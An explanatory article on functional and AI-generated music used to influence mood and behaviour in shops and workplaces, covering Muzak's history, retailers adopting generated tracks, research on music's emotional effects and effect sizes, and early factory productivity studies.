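# Generative systems that tune music and other media to steer mood and behaviour

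## What does it mean to steer people with music?

Functional music is chosen or made to affect the people who hear it, for example by making them work faster or stay longer in a shop. They aren't expected to listen to it for its own sake. Background music in supermarkets, offices and hotel lobbies is a familiar form. Jones and Schumacher (1992), in *Muzak*, a study of the best-known American supplier, similarly say that all music has social uses, but functional music has mainly practical goals and supports some other activity, such as working, buying or behaving in an orderly way in public. For most of the past century, suppliers used fixed recordings. Software can now compose the music on demand, and a few companies sell systems that change it according to what happens in the room.

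In Belgium, for example, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the DIY chain Brico have begun to replace their background music with AI-generated tracks, according to Belga's *Retail chains turn to AI-generated music, sparking fears for artists' income*. Only some of Carrefour's roughly 700 Belgian stores used the new music in October 2025, according to Neerman (2025) in *Will all music heard in stores soon be AI?*. The French parent group plans to switch completely between 2026 and 2028. Cost explains much of the change, since the tracks are royalty-free. But the retailers also want to fit the music to a season or a particular store, and Neerman describes a library tailored to the intended atmosphere of each store.

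Whether such a store is steering its shoppers depends on who chooses the music, what effect they want, whether the listener knows, and whether the music responds to the listener. These four factors can vary separately.

Grocery shoppers almost never choose the music they hear. Most grocers buy a licensed, centrally managed service with playlists matched to the brand, the target customers and the time of day, according to Canadian Grocer's *The art and science of the grocery store soundtrack* (2026). Staff often have no say either, and they dislike that. When Walmart's managers told 15,000 employees at an annual meeting that head office would stop sending out CDs and let each store pick its own music, the announcement got the biggest applause of the event, Fortune (2016) reported. Jones and Schumacher note that workers rarely had any say over Muzak in the workplace, and that companies seldom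 bought it for executive offices. Someone who plays the same recording at home to wind down may get the same effect from it, but they are steering themselves.

Music can be used to change people's mood, their behaviour, or their mood as a way to change their behaviour. Carrefour's spokesman talks about festive playlists for the holidays, a modest aim. In a dentist's waiting room, the only aim may be to keep patients calm. The supermarkets Jones and Schumacher describe went further, picking slow music so that shoppers would relax, walk more slowly, stay longer and buy more. A president of Muzak gave the same reasoning for offices and factories, where music was meant to make workers feel better because they would then probably work better.

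People differ in how much they know about the music used to steer them. A shopper may hear the music without knowing that software composed it, or know that but not that a manager picked a slow tempo to keep her in the aisles. Attention is separate from knowledge, since she can ignore the music while knowing why it is playing. *"Acoustic wallpaper" under control* (Makomaska, 2021) describes music that its sender deliberately keeps at the edge of the listener's attention, where people process sound only superficially. Repetitive, familiar music stays there most easily because a predictable pattern takes little effort to follow. Makomaska argues that, at the extreme, such music becomes a tool for changing behaviour in the interest of whoever plays it. Her model is theoretical, and she allows that the actual effects can differ from those the sender intends.

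Music systems vary in how responsive they are. A CD on repeat doesn't respond to anything, and a playlist that turns livelier at lunchtime responds only to the time of day. The Swedish start-up Tonada claims that its AI-generated shop music changes in real time in response to data from the tills and counts of people passing through, according to Tech.eu's *Tonada exits stealth with backing from Vercel's CEO and Last.fm's co-founder* (2026).

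### From wired radio to generated music

The composer Erik Satie did this first, as an artist. Between 1917 and 1923 he wrote what he called furniture music. It included pieces only four bars long, which musicians were to repeat for as long as the occasion required. One of them was for the entrance hall at a party.

Strefa Psychologii Muzyki's *Muzak, or "more than music"* traces the business to 1922, when the American general George Owen Squier planned to send music, news and advertising into homes over electrical lines. The venture took the name Muzak in 1934 or 1936 (accounts differ) and supplied hotels and restaurants in New York. During the Second World War, American war plants and shipyards piped in music around the clock. By 1946 most major American firms had Muzak in their workplaces, in programmes the company designed to keep up the pace of work.

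By 1984 restaurants, supermarkets, shopping malls and offices had overtaken factories as Muzak's main clients. During the 1980s suppliers turned to "foreground music", original recordings by known artists in a format chosen to suit each client's customers. By 2016 start-ups were selling streaming playlists to shops.

Streaming services also brought functional music to people listening alone. A Spotify spokesperson told the American broadcaster NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that there is demand for music to suit particular occasions or activities, including mood and background music. According to the same story, the journalist Liz Pelly found that Spotify pads its playlists with background tracks mass-produced by production companies. Spotify replied that such content is a very small part of its catalogue.

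Programs such as Suno can now make almost any kind of music from a short written request (Clayton, 2026, *AI-generated music rocks the music industry*). Earlier suppliers of functional music worked from a finite library and served many clients with the same tracks, because Muzak had to commission arrangements and foreground services had to license recordings. A program can produce a new track for one store on one afternoon, at little extra cost.

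### How much AI-generated music there is

Deezer, a French streaming service, uses software to detect AI-generated tracks and publishes the counts. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, and that these made up more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Music Business Worldwide reports that the figure was 10,000 a day in January 2025.

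People play very little fully AI-generated music. It accounts for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Such fraud usually involves automated plays that collect royalties. If the 85% rate still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up less than 0.5% of all streams on Deezer. The company excludes the AI-generated tracks it detects from its recommendations, so the share may be higher on services that don't.

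These counts depend on Deezer's own detector, which the company licenses to others, and the true numbers would be higher if the detector misses any tracks. The counts also leave out music played in shops. A supermarket that plays generated music from its own library does not appear in streaming statistics, however many people shop there.

### Describing a mood and measuring an effect

Psychologists usually place a mood on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. A lullaby is meant to feel pleasant and calm, a dance track pleasant and exciting, and the shrieking strings of a horror film unpleasant and exciting. The distinction matters because a shop may want to change only one. Muzak's programmers combined the two by giving each tune a single "stimulus value", from 1 for slow and mellow to 5 for bright and upbeat.

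It matters just as much whether a study measures perceived emotion, which a listener recognises in the music, or felt emotion, which the listener experiences. Someone can hear that a song is sad and still enjoy it. If a hundred people agree that a generated track sounds calm, its maker has shown that the track expresses calm, but not that it made anyone calmer.

Researchers often measure the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. The result is the effect size, d. Suppose shoppers stay in a store for 30 minutes on average without music, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and for 32 minutes with slow music. Dividing the 2-minute difference by 10 gives d = 0.2, which by convention is a small effect. An average stay of 35 minutes with music would give d = 0.5, a medium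 effect, and 38 minutes would give d = 0.8, a large one.

These numbers are easier to grasp as two bell curves, one for each group, laid over each other. The overlap is the share of the area the curves have in common.

| Effect size (d) | Overlap of the two groups | Share of the music group who stay longer than the other group's average | How often an observer guesses right whether music was on, from one person's stay |
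|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 79% | 66% |

At d = 0.2, the two groups of shoppers look almost the same, and an observer who knows how long one person stayed can guess that person's group barely better than by tossing a coin. Even at d = 0.5, the two groups' curves share four-fifths of their area. These figures assume that the lengths of stay in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, which is only roughly true of real shopping trips.

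Percentage changes are easy to confuse with standardised effect sizes. Tonada cites research in which the tempo of background music changed sales by more than 30%. Because spending varies a great deal between customers, a large percentage change can be a modest standardised effect. If the average customer spends €30 with a standard deviation of €30, a 30% rise is €9, or d = 0.3. A shopkeeper would be very pleased with that increase, though individual customers probably wouldn't notice it.

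The most direct evidence on such claims comes from field experiments, which measure output or sales in a real workplace, shop or service. For example, VU Amsterdam describes a test of slower music in 140 Dutch stores. A laboratory study can control more of the conditions, but its volunteers are not shopping with their own money.

### What a generator adds, and what it does not

A generator is a model that produces new audio, images, video or text from a prompt or another control signal. Suno, for example, generates a song from a description that the user types. It can do this without measuring how the song affects listeners.

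An optimiser tries variants, measures a chosen outcome, called its objective, and shifts towards the variants that raise it. It need not generate anything. A service that tries several orderings of an existing playlist and keeps the one that people abandon least is an optimiser whose objective is listening time. Entuned, a very small vendor of shop music, advertises a system that both generates a continuous stream of music and tests musical features against how long shoppers stay, what share of them buy and how much they put in the basket, according to Product Hunt's *Entuned*. The listing is the vendor's own description and gives no results. The choice of objective matters because music that keeps people in a shop longer may not make them buy more, and neither outcome measures whether they enjoyed the visit.

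In a closed loop, measurements of the listener continually change what the listener hears. For example, headphones might slow the music when the wearer's pulse rises, then check the pulse again. Tonada's product is a looser case because its data describe a whole room of customers. Till receipts can close the loop if the music affects buying, but the product also uses the weather and the time of day, which cannot close it because the music has no effect on them.

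A closed loop also doesn't have to involve learning. A shop could set a fixed rule that the music's tempo rises whenever the queue grows, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. An optimiser would change the rule according to what had worked on the people in that shop.

### When steering is covert

A working definition of covert manipulation is influence on a person's choices that works by being hidden from them and bypasses their deliberation. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this definition, but it distinguishes a supermarket's use of music to steer shoppers from a listener's choice of a calming playlist for herself. It also excludes much ordinary shop music, which customers may hear, understand and disregard. The risk from any particular system depends on how strong its effect is, how well its influence is hidden, and how many people it reaches.

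The total effect of music on behaviour depends on both how strongly it affects each person and how many people hear it. If one shopper in ten makes an unplanned purchase, and music shifts everyone's inclination to do so by d = 0.2, the share rises from 10% to about 14%, assuming that inclination follows a bell curve. This makes little difference to any one shopper, but it adds about 40,000 purchases among a million shoppers. Functional music has had audiences of this size for decades. Jones and Schumacher cite an estimate that around 1990 more than 80 million people in some 20 countries heard Muzak's products every day.

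Hiddenness is harder to measure, and the best recent figures concern only where the music came from. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of music streaming users surveyed in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer's own data showed that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October 2026 already had at least one such track in their playlists. The two figures describe different groups, and the second includes people with only one such track in a large collection, but many listeners are clearly wrong about what they have saved. A label could correct that mistake, but a shopper would not learn from it that somebody had chosen the tempo to slow her down.

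Keeping music unnoticed may also limit its effect on people. In Makomaska's model, loud, novel or complex sounds draw attention automatically, so a sender who wants the music to go unnoticed has to keep it mild and predictable.

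## How does music change a listener's mood, and by how much?

Music affects mood through several processes. Some depend on the sound itself, such as how loud or fast it is, and affect most people in much the same way. Others depend on what the listener remembers or expects, so the same song may cheer up one listener and sadden another.

The fullest list of these processes comes from the Swedish psychologist Patrik Juslin and his colleagues. *Emotional responses to music* (Juslin and Västfjäll, 2008) described six, and *Emotions, Mechanisms, and Individual Differences in Music Listening* (Juslin, Sakka and colleagues, 2022) worked with eight. In everyday life, people mostly have emotions about events that help or threaten their goals. Music seldom does either, yet people cry at it, and the list is meant to explain why.

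### The routes from sound to mood

Music affects mood most quickly through its loudness and speed, which change the listener's arousal. The brain stem processes sound early in hearing and reacts to sudden, loud, harsh or fast sounds as possible emergencies. Juslin and Västfjäll cite studies in which loud music raised the heart rates of unborn babies and soft music lowered them. People don't have to learn this response, so an experimenter could test for it by looking for a jump in heart rate or sweating straight after a loud chord, even in people who had never heard that kind of music. The reflex can explain why music wakes people up or settles them down, but not why one song makes a person proud and another makes them homesick.

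Mode (major or minor) and harmony are supposed to affect valence, which is how pleasant a listener feels. In Western music, fast pieces in a major key usually sound happy and slow pieces in a minor key usually sound sad. The typical "happy" test piece is both fast and major, so comparing it with a sad piece can't show whether tempo or mode caused the difference. An experimenter would have to play the same piece in four versions (fast major, fast minor, slow major and slow minor) and check whether mode alone changed how pleasant people felt. Harmony also has a more physical basis in the ear, which sorts sound into frequency bands. Two tones sound harshest together when they are about a quarter of a band apart.

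A strong beat may also pull the body's rhythms towards it, which researchers call entrainment. *Music listening and stress recovery in healthy individuals* (Adiasto, Beckers and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which gradual changes in tempo predicted similar changes in heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. That fits entrainment, but a faster tempo could also speed up the heart just by making people more alert. Breaths or heartbeats that stayed in time with the beat as it sped up or slowed down would be better evidence.

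Some of the ways music changes mood depend on the listener's past. A tune that has often accompanied something pleasant can come to feel pleasant by itself, whether or not the listener noticed the pairing. Experimenters can test this by creating the association themselves. Juslin and Västfjäll describe experiments from 1954 in which Razran changed people's attitudes to pieces of music by giving them free lunches, at least when they didn't know his purpose. In a 1992 experiment by Blair and Shimp, people who had first heard a piece of music in an unpleasant situation later thought less of a product presented with it. A song can also bring back the memory of a particular event, such as the evening someone met their partner. Listeners are aware of such memories, so experimenters can ask about them.

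Listeners who know a musical style anticipate what comes next as a piece unfolds, and they may feel tension when the music delays a resolution or changes key without warning. An experimenter could isolate the effect of expectation by changing a single chord and keeping everything else the same. If expectation causes the tension, only listeners who know the style should react, and they should react at that chord.

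Juslin calls another route contagion. A slow, low, trembling cello resembles a sad voice, and listeners may inwardly imitate it and catch the sadness, much as people catch moods from one another's faces. In a brain-imaging study by Koelsch and colleagues, music activated areas that prepare the voice to make sounds, although nobody was singing. Juslin and Västfjäll treat this as tentative support for contagion. A more direct test would compare responses to the same melody with and without the voice-like features. The remaining two items on the list are mental images that the music suggests, such as a landscape, and admiration for the music as art. Researchers detect both mainly by asking listeners.

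Music can also calm people by masking, or covering up, sounds that annoy or worry them, such as a dentist's drill. Masking isn't on Juslin's list because it doesn't require the music to evoke anything. If masking explained a calming effect, a steady hiss of the same loudness would work about as well as music, and the effect would disappear in a quiet room. Experiments that compare music with silence in a quiet laboratory therefore can't detect masking, and they may understate what music does in a noisy waiting room.

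Juslin and colleagues investigated which of the eight mechanisms matter most. They recruited 44 people in Uppsala, who each listened to 40 one-minute excerpts randomly selected from 12 genres. After each excerpt, the listeners rated their feelings and answered one question per mechanism, such as whether the music had startled them or brought back memories. They reported a captivating rhythm most often and being startled least often. These answers predicted their feelings better than 14 measured features of the sound did. In the group's earlier experiments, some pieces that made people sad were faster than pieces that made them happy, which would be hard to explain if tempo acted directly on valence.

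The Uppsala result is weaker than it looks because listeners rated their feelings and the supposed causes in the same sitting, so someone who enjoyed a song may have rated everything generously. Agreeing that a song has a captivating rhythm also doesn't show that the listener's heartbeat followed it. The group's earlier experiments are more convincing because the researchers edited music to include or leave out what would trigger a particular mechanism. In one, the intended mechanism could be identified from the questionnaire answers 75% of the time.

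### How researchers induce a mood

In a typical mood induction experiment, people rate their mood, listen to several minutes of randomly assigned happy or sad music, and rate their mood again. A comparison group may hear different music, meaningless tones or nothing. Some researchers add instructions, such as to imagine a scene that suits the music. Jallais and Gilet, in *Inducing changes in arousal and valence*, compared music plus guided imagery with a procedure in which people recalled events from their own lives. Most researchers who use these methods are studying something else, such as how happiness affects gambling, and need a quick way to make people happy first.

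*Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) pooled 250 effects from 11 methods of changing people's moods. Researchers found it easier to make people feel worse than better. For bad moods, music worked about as well as a film or story presented without further instructions. For good moods, films and stories were considerably more effective than music or any other method. This matters for functional music because shops and employers mostly want people to feel better.

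*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a much larger pooled analysis, covered 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations, far above the conventional threshold for a large effect. But that average covers every kind of mood induction, so it isn't an estimate for music. Unlike shoppers, people in these studies also usually pay full attention to whatever the experimenter shows or plays them.

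### The size of the effect

The most widely cited figures for music come from research on stress. *Music Interventions for Stress Reduction* (De Witte, 2021) pooled 104 randomised trials with 9,617 participants. Music reduced bodily signs of stress by 0.380 standard deviations (d) and self-reported stress and anxiety by 0.545. If the scores follow bell curves, about 71% of people who had music reported less stress than the average person in the comparison groups. Of the bodily measures, heart rate changed most (0.456), followed by stress hormones (0.349) and blood pressure (0.343).

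The comparison groups in those trials received usual care or another intervention. Many participants were patients having surgery or other medical procedures, and some had music therapy, in which a trained therapist works with the patient and may sing or play with them. So the 0.545 isn't an estimate of how a supermarket playlist affects healthy shoppers.

Adiasto and colleagues pooled 14 laboratory experiments in which 706 healthy adults did something stressful, such as counting backwards from 9,000 in steps of 17 while an experimenter told them they were too slow. Afterwards, some listened to music while others sat in silence or heard another sound, such as an audiobook. The average benefit of music was only 0.15 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with anything from slight harm to a medium-sized benefit.

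The gap may have more to do with timing than with patients being more frightened and so having more room to improve. De Witte found no significant difference between medical and non-medical settings, which counts against the fear explanation. Patients often hear music before or during the procedure, while the threat is still there. In the laboratory experiments, the music started after the ordeal had ended, when everyone was calming down anyway, so it had to improve on that natural recovery.

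Other pooled results mostly fall between these two. *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* (2025) pools 59 studies of people exercising and reports that music made them feel better and more energetic. *Psychological effects of music listening habits on emotional wellbeing and cognitive performance* reports a small reduction in anxiety from listening to music across 10 studies. Sella, Vincenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Music Listening on Cognition and Affective State in Older Adults*, pooled studies of healthy people aged 60 and over and found that happy-sounding music raised their arousal. The results varied too much to establish whether it also made them feel better.

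In the table below, a positive number means less stress or anxiety, or higher arousal or pleasantness. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Source | Listeners | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Witte | Adults, many of them patients | Bodily stress | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| de Witte | Adults, many of them patients | Reported stress and anxiety | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.66 |
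| Adiasto and colleagues | Healthy adults after a stressful task | Recovery, all measures | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.52 |
| Sella and colleagues | Healthy adults aged 60 and over | Arousal | 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.74 |
| Sella and colleagues | Healthy adults aged 60 and over | Pleasantness | 0.79 | −0.25 to 1.84 |
| *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* | People exercising | Pleasantness | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
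| *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* | People exercising | Arousal | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| *Psychological effects of music listening habits on emotional wellbeing and cognitive performance* | Adults listening to music | Anxiety | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.45 |

The measured effect can depend heavily on the comparison group. *Music therapy for stress reduction*, a meta-analysis of trials run by trained therapists, gives an average effect size of 0.723. The effects were larger when the comparison group was on a waiting list than when it received usual care or another way of reducing stress. They were also larger in trials that didn't assign people at random.

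### How long it lasts

Emotions from music usually fade within the hour. Juslin and Västfjäll say they last about 5 to 40 minutes. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, people who had just heard happy music rated themselves happier than people who had heard sad music or random tones. About 10 minutes later, after a round of lottery choices, the groups' ratings no longer differed.

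Shops and offices, however, play music continuously. *Emotional Induction Through Music* describes an earlier experiment in which happy or sad music played throughout a 90-minute session while people did memory tasks. The effect on mood weakened as the session went on, but the groups still differed reliably. This is closer to working a long shift in a shop than listening to a single song through headphones would be, but the participants rated their moods at intervals, which regularly reminded them to think about how they felt.

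Researchers know much less about effects over weeks or months. Most of the trials in de Witte's analysis tested short interventions, often a single session. Garrido, Bangert and Schubert warn in *Mood induction studies* that researchers can easily mistake an intense, brief reaction for a lasting change in mood.

### Guesswork, wrong questions and missing placebos

If a researcher plays a funeral march and then asks people how sad they feel, most can work out what answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it. Westermann and colleagues found evidence of this. Effects tended to be smaller when experimenters guarded against it or didn't tell people the purpose of the study. They were also smaller for behaviour than for people's own reports of their mood. But the behavioural effects didn't disappear, so wanting to please the researcher can explain only part of the result.

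Behavioural tests can measure mood in ways that few participants would guess. In studies that Juslin and Västfjäll list, people who had heard happy music wrote down the numbers from 100 to 1 faster than people who had heard sad music. They also judged distances to be shorter and saw more happiness in facial expressions.

Listeners may also report the emotion they perceive in the music instead of the emotion they feel. Juslin and Västfjäll note that most research on music and emotion has measured perceived emotion. Careful experimenters explain the difference, as Juslin and colleagues did in Uppsala, and listeners seem able to follow the instruction. This error is less likely in the stress trials, because a standard anxiety questionnaire asks whether the person feels tense or worried and doesn't mention music.

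Music trials also lack a proper placebo, because people know whether they are hearing music and many expect it to relax them. Measuring heart rate doesn't fully solve this, since expecting to relax may itself relax a person. Comparing two pieces that should have opposite effects helps. In *Music Listening, Emotion, and Cognition in Older Adults*, Mozart raised listeners' arousal and Albinoni lowered it, while a control group's arousal stayed the same. A general belief that music is good for you can't explain these opposite effects, though participants could still have guessed which effect each piece was supposed to have.

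### Does music cause real emotions?

Some scholars think that researchers are measuring something other than emotion. The psychologist Vladimir Konečni has written that instrumental music "cannot directly induce genuine emotions in listeners", and the philosopher Peter Kivy and the psychologist Klaus Scherer have denied that it produces ordinary sadness, happiness or anger. Their case rests largely on appraisal, the judgement of how an event affects one's own life. Someone listening to a sad cello has not suffered a loss, as a grieving person has. On this view, the listener recognises sadness in the music, is perhaps moved by its beauty, and calls the result sadness for lack of a better word.

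Juslin and Västfjäll reply that an emotion normally has several parts, and that music produces nearly all of them. Listeners report feelings, they smile, frown and weep, and their heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and hormones change. Brain areas that are active in other emotions, including the amygdala, also respond. Only appraisal is missing, and Juslin and Västfjäll argue that its absence shows only that emotions can arise in other ways.

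Physiological evidence that music changes mood is limited because most of it concerns arousal, and signs of arousal such as a faster heartbeat also occur for other reasons, such as climbing stairs. *Emotional Induction Through Music* reports that skin sweating increases when sad music gives people pleasurable chills, but can also increase when they find the music unpleasant. Skin measurements alone therefore can't show whether a listener is enjoying the music. Facial muscle activity is more informative because smiling and frowning use different muscles.

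People who listen to music around a stressful event can report a better mood than those who don't, yet show more physical signs of stress. Adiasto and colleagues describe an experiment in which 143 people inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide to provoke a stress reaction. Those who then listened to music reported a better mood than the control group, but their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose more. In another experiment, people chose relaxing or happy music to play after a harassing arithmetic test. Their mood improved more than that of people who sat in silence or heard other audio, but their systolic blood pressure stayed higher. Although a sceptic can say that a genuine emotion would show up consistently in both mind and body, researchers disagree about how closely the parts of an ordinary emotion move together, so this mismatch may not be specific to music.

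A shop manager who wants customers to walk more slowly needs to lower their arousal a little, and it makes no difference to her whether a philosopher would call the result an emotion. That question matters more for products that promise happiness or relief from sadness, because measurements of arousal can't support those promises.

### Chosen music and different listeners

People often respond more strongly to music they have picked themselves. They know the songs, which can bring back memories and associations, and they know what usually works for them. Choosing may also restore a sense of control after something stressful. In a 1994 trial summarised in *The effect of background music on stress in the operating surgeon*, 50 surgeons did mental arithmetic while researchers measured their pulse, blood pressure and sweating. They showed the least stress with their own music, more with Pachelbel's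 Canon, and the most with no music. They were also faster and more accurate with their own choice than with Pachelbel.

Pooled results don't settle whether music has a larger effect when listeners choose it themselves. Adiasto and colleagues calculated a benefit of 0.336 for music that participants chose and 0.030 for music that experimenters chose, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. De Witte found no significant difference between the two, and *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* reports none either. Part of the trouble is that researchers use "self-selected" both for favourites that participants bring and for tracks that participants pick from a researcher's list of soothing music.

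Even close repeats of the same experiment can produce different results. Adiasto and colleagues describe two experiments by Groarke and colleagues, with 70 and 75 participants. Each compared music that participants chose themselves with *Weightless*, a slow track by the British group Marconi Union, after a stressful task. Both kinds of music left people less anxious than the control group in the first experiment, but neither did in the second.

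Comparing a surgeon's favourite record with Pachelbel is also flawed, because the music differs as well as who chose it. A fairer design would play each person's selection to a second person who hadn't chosen it. If the second person calmed down just as much, the sound would explain the effect; if not, the explanation would be familiarity or choice, which a newly generated track can't easily supply. A new track has no personal memories attached to it, although it may resemble songs that do.

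Listeners differ widely in their responses even when they all hear the same music. On a scale from 0 to 4, the least responsive listener in the Uppsala test averaged 0.7 for happiness and the most responsive averaged 2.8. Juslin and colleagues also found that the links between mechanisms and emotions differed from person to person. For example, one listener may respond to a memory and another to the singer's voice.

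A small average effect, such as 0.15, could mean that music calms nearly everyone very slightly, or that it calms some people a good deal and irritates others. Most experiments test each person only once, so researchers can't tell which is true. To find out, they would have to play the same kinds of music to the same people on several occasions and see whether each person's reactions were consistent.

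## Did music make people work faster?

Factories were a good place to test whether music raised output, because managers there already counted what people made. The early evidence suggests that it did so by a few per cent in simple, repetitive handwork. There is little sign of a gain in complicated work, and the most precise-sounding claims came from a company that sold the music.

### The paper-cracker experiment

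In 1937, two British industrial psychologists, S. Wyatt and J. N. Langdon, published the best-known early experiment in a report on fatigue and boredom. They studied 68 workers, aged 14 to 35, who made paper crackers, for 24 weeks. *Music in Factory*, a newspaper summary from that April, gives the results. Output averaged 6% more with gramophone music from 10 to 11.15 a.m. than in the period without music. It rose by 2.6% when music played twice in a spell of work, and by 4.4% when it played in alternate half-hours. Output gradually fell to its original level over five later weeks without music.

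A 6% rise equals about half an hour's extra work in an eight-hour day. The return to the starting level makes it more believable that music caused the rise, since workers who had become quicker through practice would have stayed quick. But output fell gradually, and if music had simply set the pace of work, it should have dropped on the first morning without music. Something slower to change, such as morale or habit, probably played some part.

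Other newspapers printed larger numbers. *Monotonous Jobs* (Taranaki Central Press, 1937) gives increases of 6.2% to 11.3% "at different tests" and a total daily increase of 2.6% to 6%. *Working to Music* quotes the research board as saying that output rose by 6.2% to 11.3% when music was playing. The larger range therefore seems to apply to the periods with music and the smaller one to the whole day.

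The two ranges are consistent for music played in alternate half-hours, since a rise of 8.8% while it played, and none in between, would give 4.4% overall. The figures for the single morning session are harder to reconcile, because even an 11.3% rise lasting 75 minutes would lift an eight-hour day's output by less than 2%. Either some of the gain carried over into the silent hours, or the "daily" figure covers a shorter period of work.

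The workers produced the most with one-steps, followed by fox-trots, waltzes, marches and light music such as selections from *The Mikado*. Arousal alone can't explain that order. Workers said that both marches and one-steps made them lively and restless, yet they produced less to marches than to waltzes. One woman liked waltzes but complained that "they make me feel sleepy and languid".

The workers told the psychologists that they worked better because they talked less, and that the music took their minds off their troubles, according to Taranaki Central Press. If talking less was the main cause, the same records would do little for someone who already worked alone.

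### Music While You Work

Jones and Schumacher call the 1937 report something of a blueprint for the first mass use of music in British workplaces. From 1940 the BBC broadcast *Music While You Work*, a programme of light music that factories played through loudspeakers. The government wanted it to relieve fatigue and keep up production in armaments factories. According to *Instrumental music?* (2006), a history of these broadcasts, industrial psychologists promoted the music and drew up scientific principles for broadcasting it.

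An interview in The Quietus' *Whistle While You Work* says that the psychologists settled on two half-hour sessions of music. Wyatt and Langdon had recommended more, either one to two hours in each spell of work or alternate half-hours. The interview also says that workers used the broadcasts to mask factory noise, which benefited them whether or not they worked faster.

Some music seemed to slow people down. Researchers at a wartime ammunition factory in Australia found that operators tended to match the rhythm of slow crooners, according to *Music While You Work* (1946), a newspaper report that shares the programme's name. The Australian labour department's list of harmful music also included very slow waltzes, rumbas, hymns, Bing Crosby and "Deep in the Heart of Texas", a clap-along song.

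In the United States, the War Production Board sent the conductor and composer Wheeler Beckett to study how music affected the war effort. *Music in War Plants* (Beckett, 1943) covered 100 plants in 25 states, 76 of which played recorded music. In 87% of those 76, managers and workers' representatives said that music improved morale, and in 57% they said that it increased production. The few who estimated the increase put it at 5% to 10%, but Beckett admitted that they had little factual data to support their estimates.

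Beckett recorded a "yes" on production only if everyone he asked at the plant agreed. But he looked for plants that used music, so he would have missed any that had tried it and given up. Half of the programmes had also been running for less than five months.

In the survey, 66% of plants with over an hour of music per shift claimed higher production, against one in six of those with less than half an hour. The difference may come from the jobs rather than the hours of music. Most of the plants with little music were shipyards, aircraft factories and ordnance works. Riveting drowned out music in many of them, and Beckett thought shipbuilding less repetitive and boring than other work. The plants with long programmes often made things like radio parts, and many people there did the same small task all day.

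Beckett also noted that on many production lines the machine sets the pace, so no music can make the workers faster. Music could still help there if people made fewer mistakes or were absent less often. He concluded that its main value lay in relaxing tension and making work more pleasant, "not in speeding up the worker to greater effort".

### How Stimulus Progression worked

Before Muzak moved into shops, it sold employers a way of timing music, called Stimulus Progression, that was supposed to lift workers when they were most tired.

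Muzak's arrangers began by making familiar songs harder to notice, taking out the singing, smoothing over sudden changes of volume or tempo, and avoiding improvised solos. Jane Jarvis, a former Muzak director, explained that words start people thinking and forming opinions. Another executive worried that a drill-press operator who heard bebop would soon be "beating time instead of working". By the early 1950s Muzak had also dropped hillbilly, polka and Hawaiian music, because more than a third of the listeners in its surveys objected to them.

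Programmers then gave each arrangement a stimulus value from 1 to 5, based on its tempo, rhythm, instrumentation and orchestra size. They grouped the tunes into 15-minute blocks, each ordered from least to most stimulating. A block might open with a slow string piece rated 2 and end with a bright brass piece rated 5. Fifteen minutes of silence followed each block, because the programmers believed continuous music lost its effect.

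They placed the day's strongest lift at mid-morning and mid-afternoon, when they expected workers to tire. According to Jones and Schumacher, the climb within each block was also meant to give workers a feeling of moving forward in jobs that never seemed to get anywhere.

This schedule assumed that everyone in a building got tired at about the same time. A system that tracked each worker could time the music more exactly, though European law restricts software that infers people's emotions at work.

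Sources disagree about when Muzak invented the method. Popular histories often date it to the 1940s. Jones and Schumacher trace it to a board of scientific advisers that Muzak set up in 1966, and to military research from earlier that decade. *Stimulus Progression*, an account by Mood Media, the company that now owns Muzak, places it after Muzak's expansion in the 1950s and lists demonstration albums from the 1960s onwards.

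Both dates may be partly right. In 1943 Beckett advised factories to play music towards the end of the first half of a shift and again after lunch, to counter fatigue. The idea of timing music to tiredness therefore dates from 1943 or earlier, but the evidence for the scores and the rising blocks is later.

### What Muzak's own studies showed

In the military research on vigilance tasks, such as tracking targets on a radar screen, people stayed alert more consistently when the music became steadily more stimulating. Muzak then reported that its own sequences of increasingly stimulating music improved workers' efficiency much more than the same kind of music in random order.

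The comparison was sensible because both groups heard music and could equally expect it to help them. But James Keenan, who reported it, headed Muzak's board of advisers. Staying awake at a radar screen is also a different problem from typing invoices or packing boxes.

In 1958 Muzak studied the accounts payable department of Lever Brothers, the soap maker, and reported that people typing cheques made 38.6% fewer errors with its music playing. It ran similar studies at the toolmaker Black & Decker, the watchmaker Bulova and a Mississippi power company, among others.

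The 38.6% drop in typing errors means little without the number of typists and errors behind it. A small office could go from 13 errors one week to 8 the next, which is a drop of 38.5%. It also matters whether the typists slowed down, and whether a similar office without music improved over the same weeks. Jones and Schumacher, who collected these claims, give none of these details. If the 1960s date for Stimulus Progression is right, the Lever Brothers study didn't test that method.

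### Independent tests and the Hawthorne problem

Researchers who weren't selling music were more skeptical. In 1949 McGehee and Gardner tested music in a complex industrial job and found no effect on production. Uhrbrock's *Music on the Job* (1961), a review of research on productivity and morale, concluded that the claims of increased production were unproven.

These results are consistent with the cracker experiment. Someone doing the same simple movement thousands of times a day has attention to spare and is likely to be bored, and music can relieve that boredom. A complex job already takes up most of a person's attention, so there is less boredom to relieve and music is more likely to interrupt the work.

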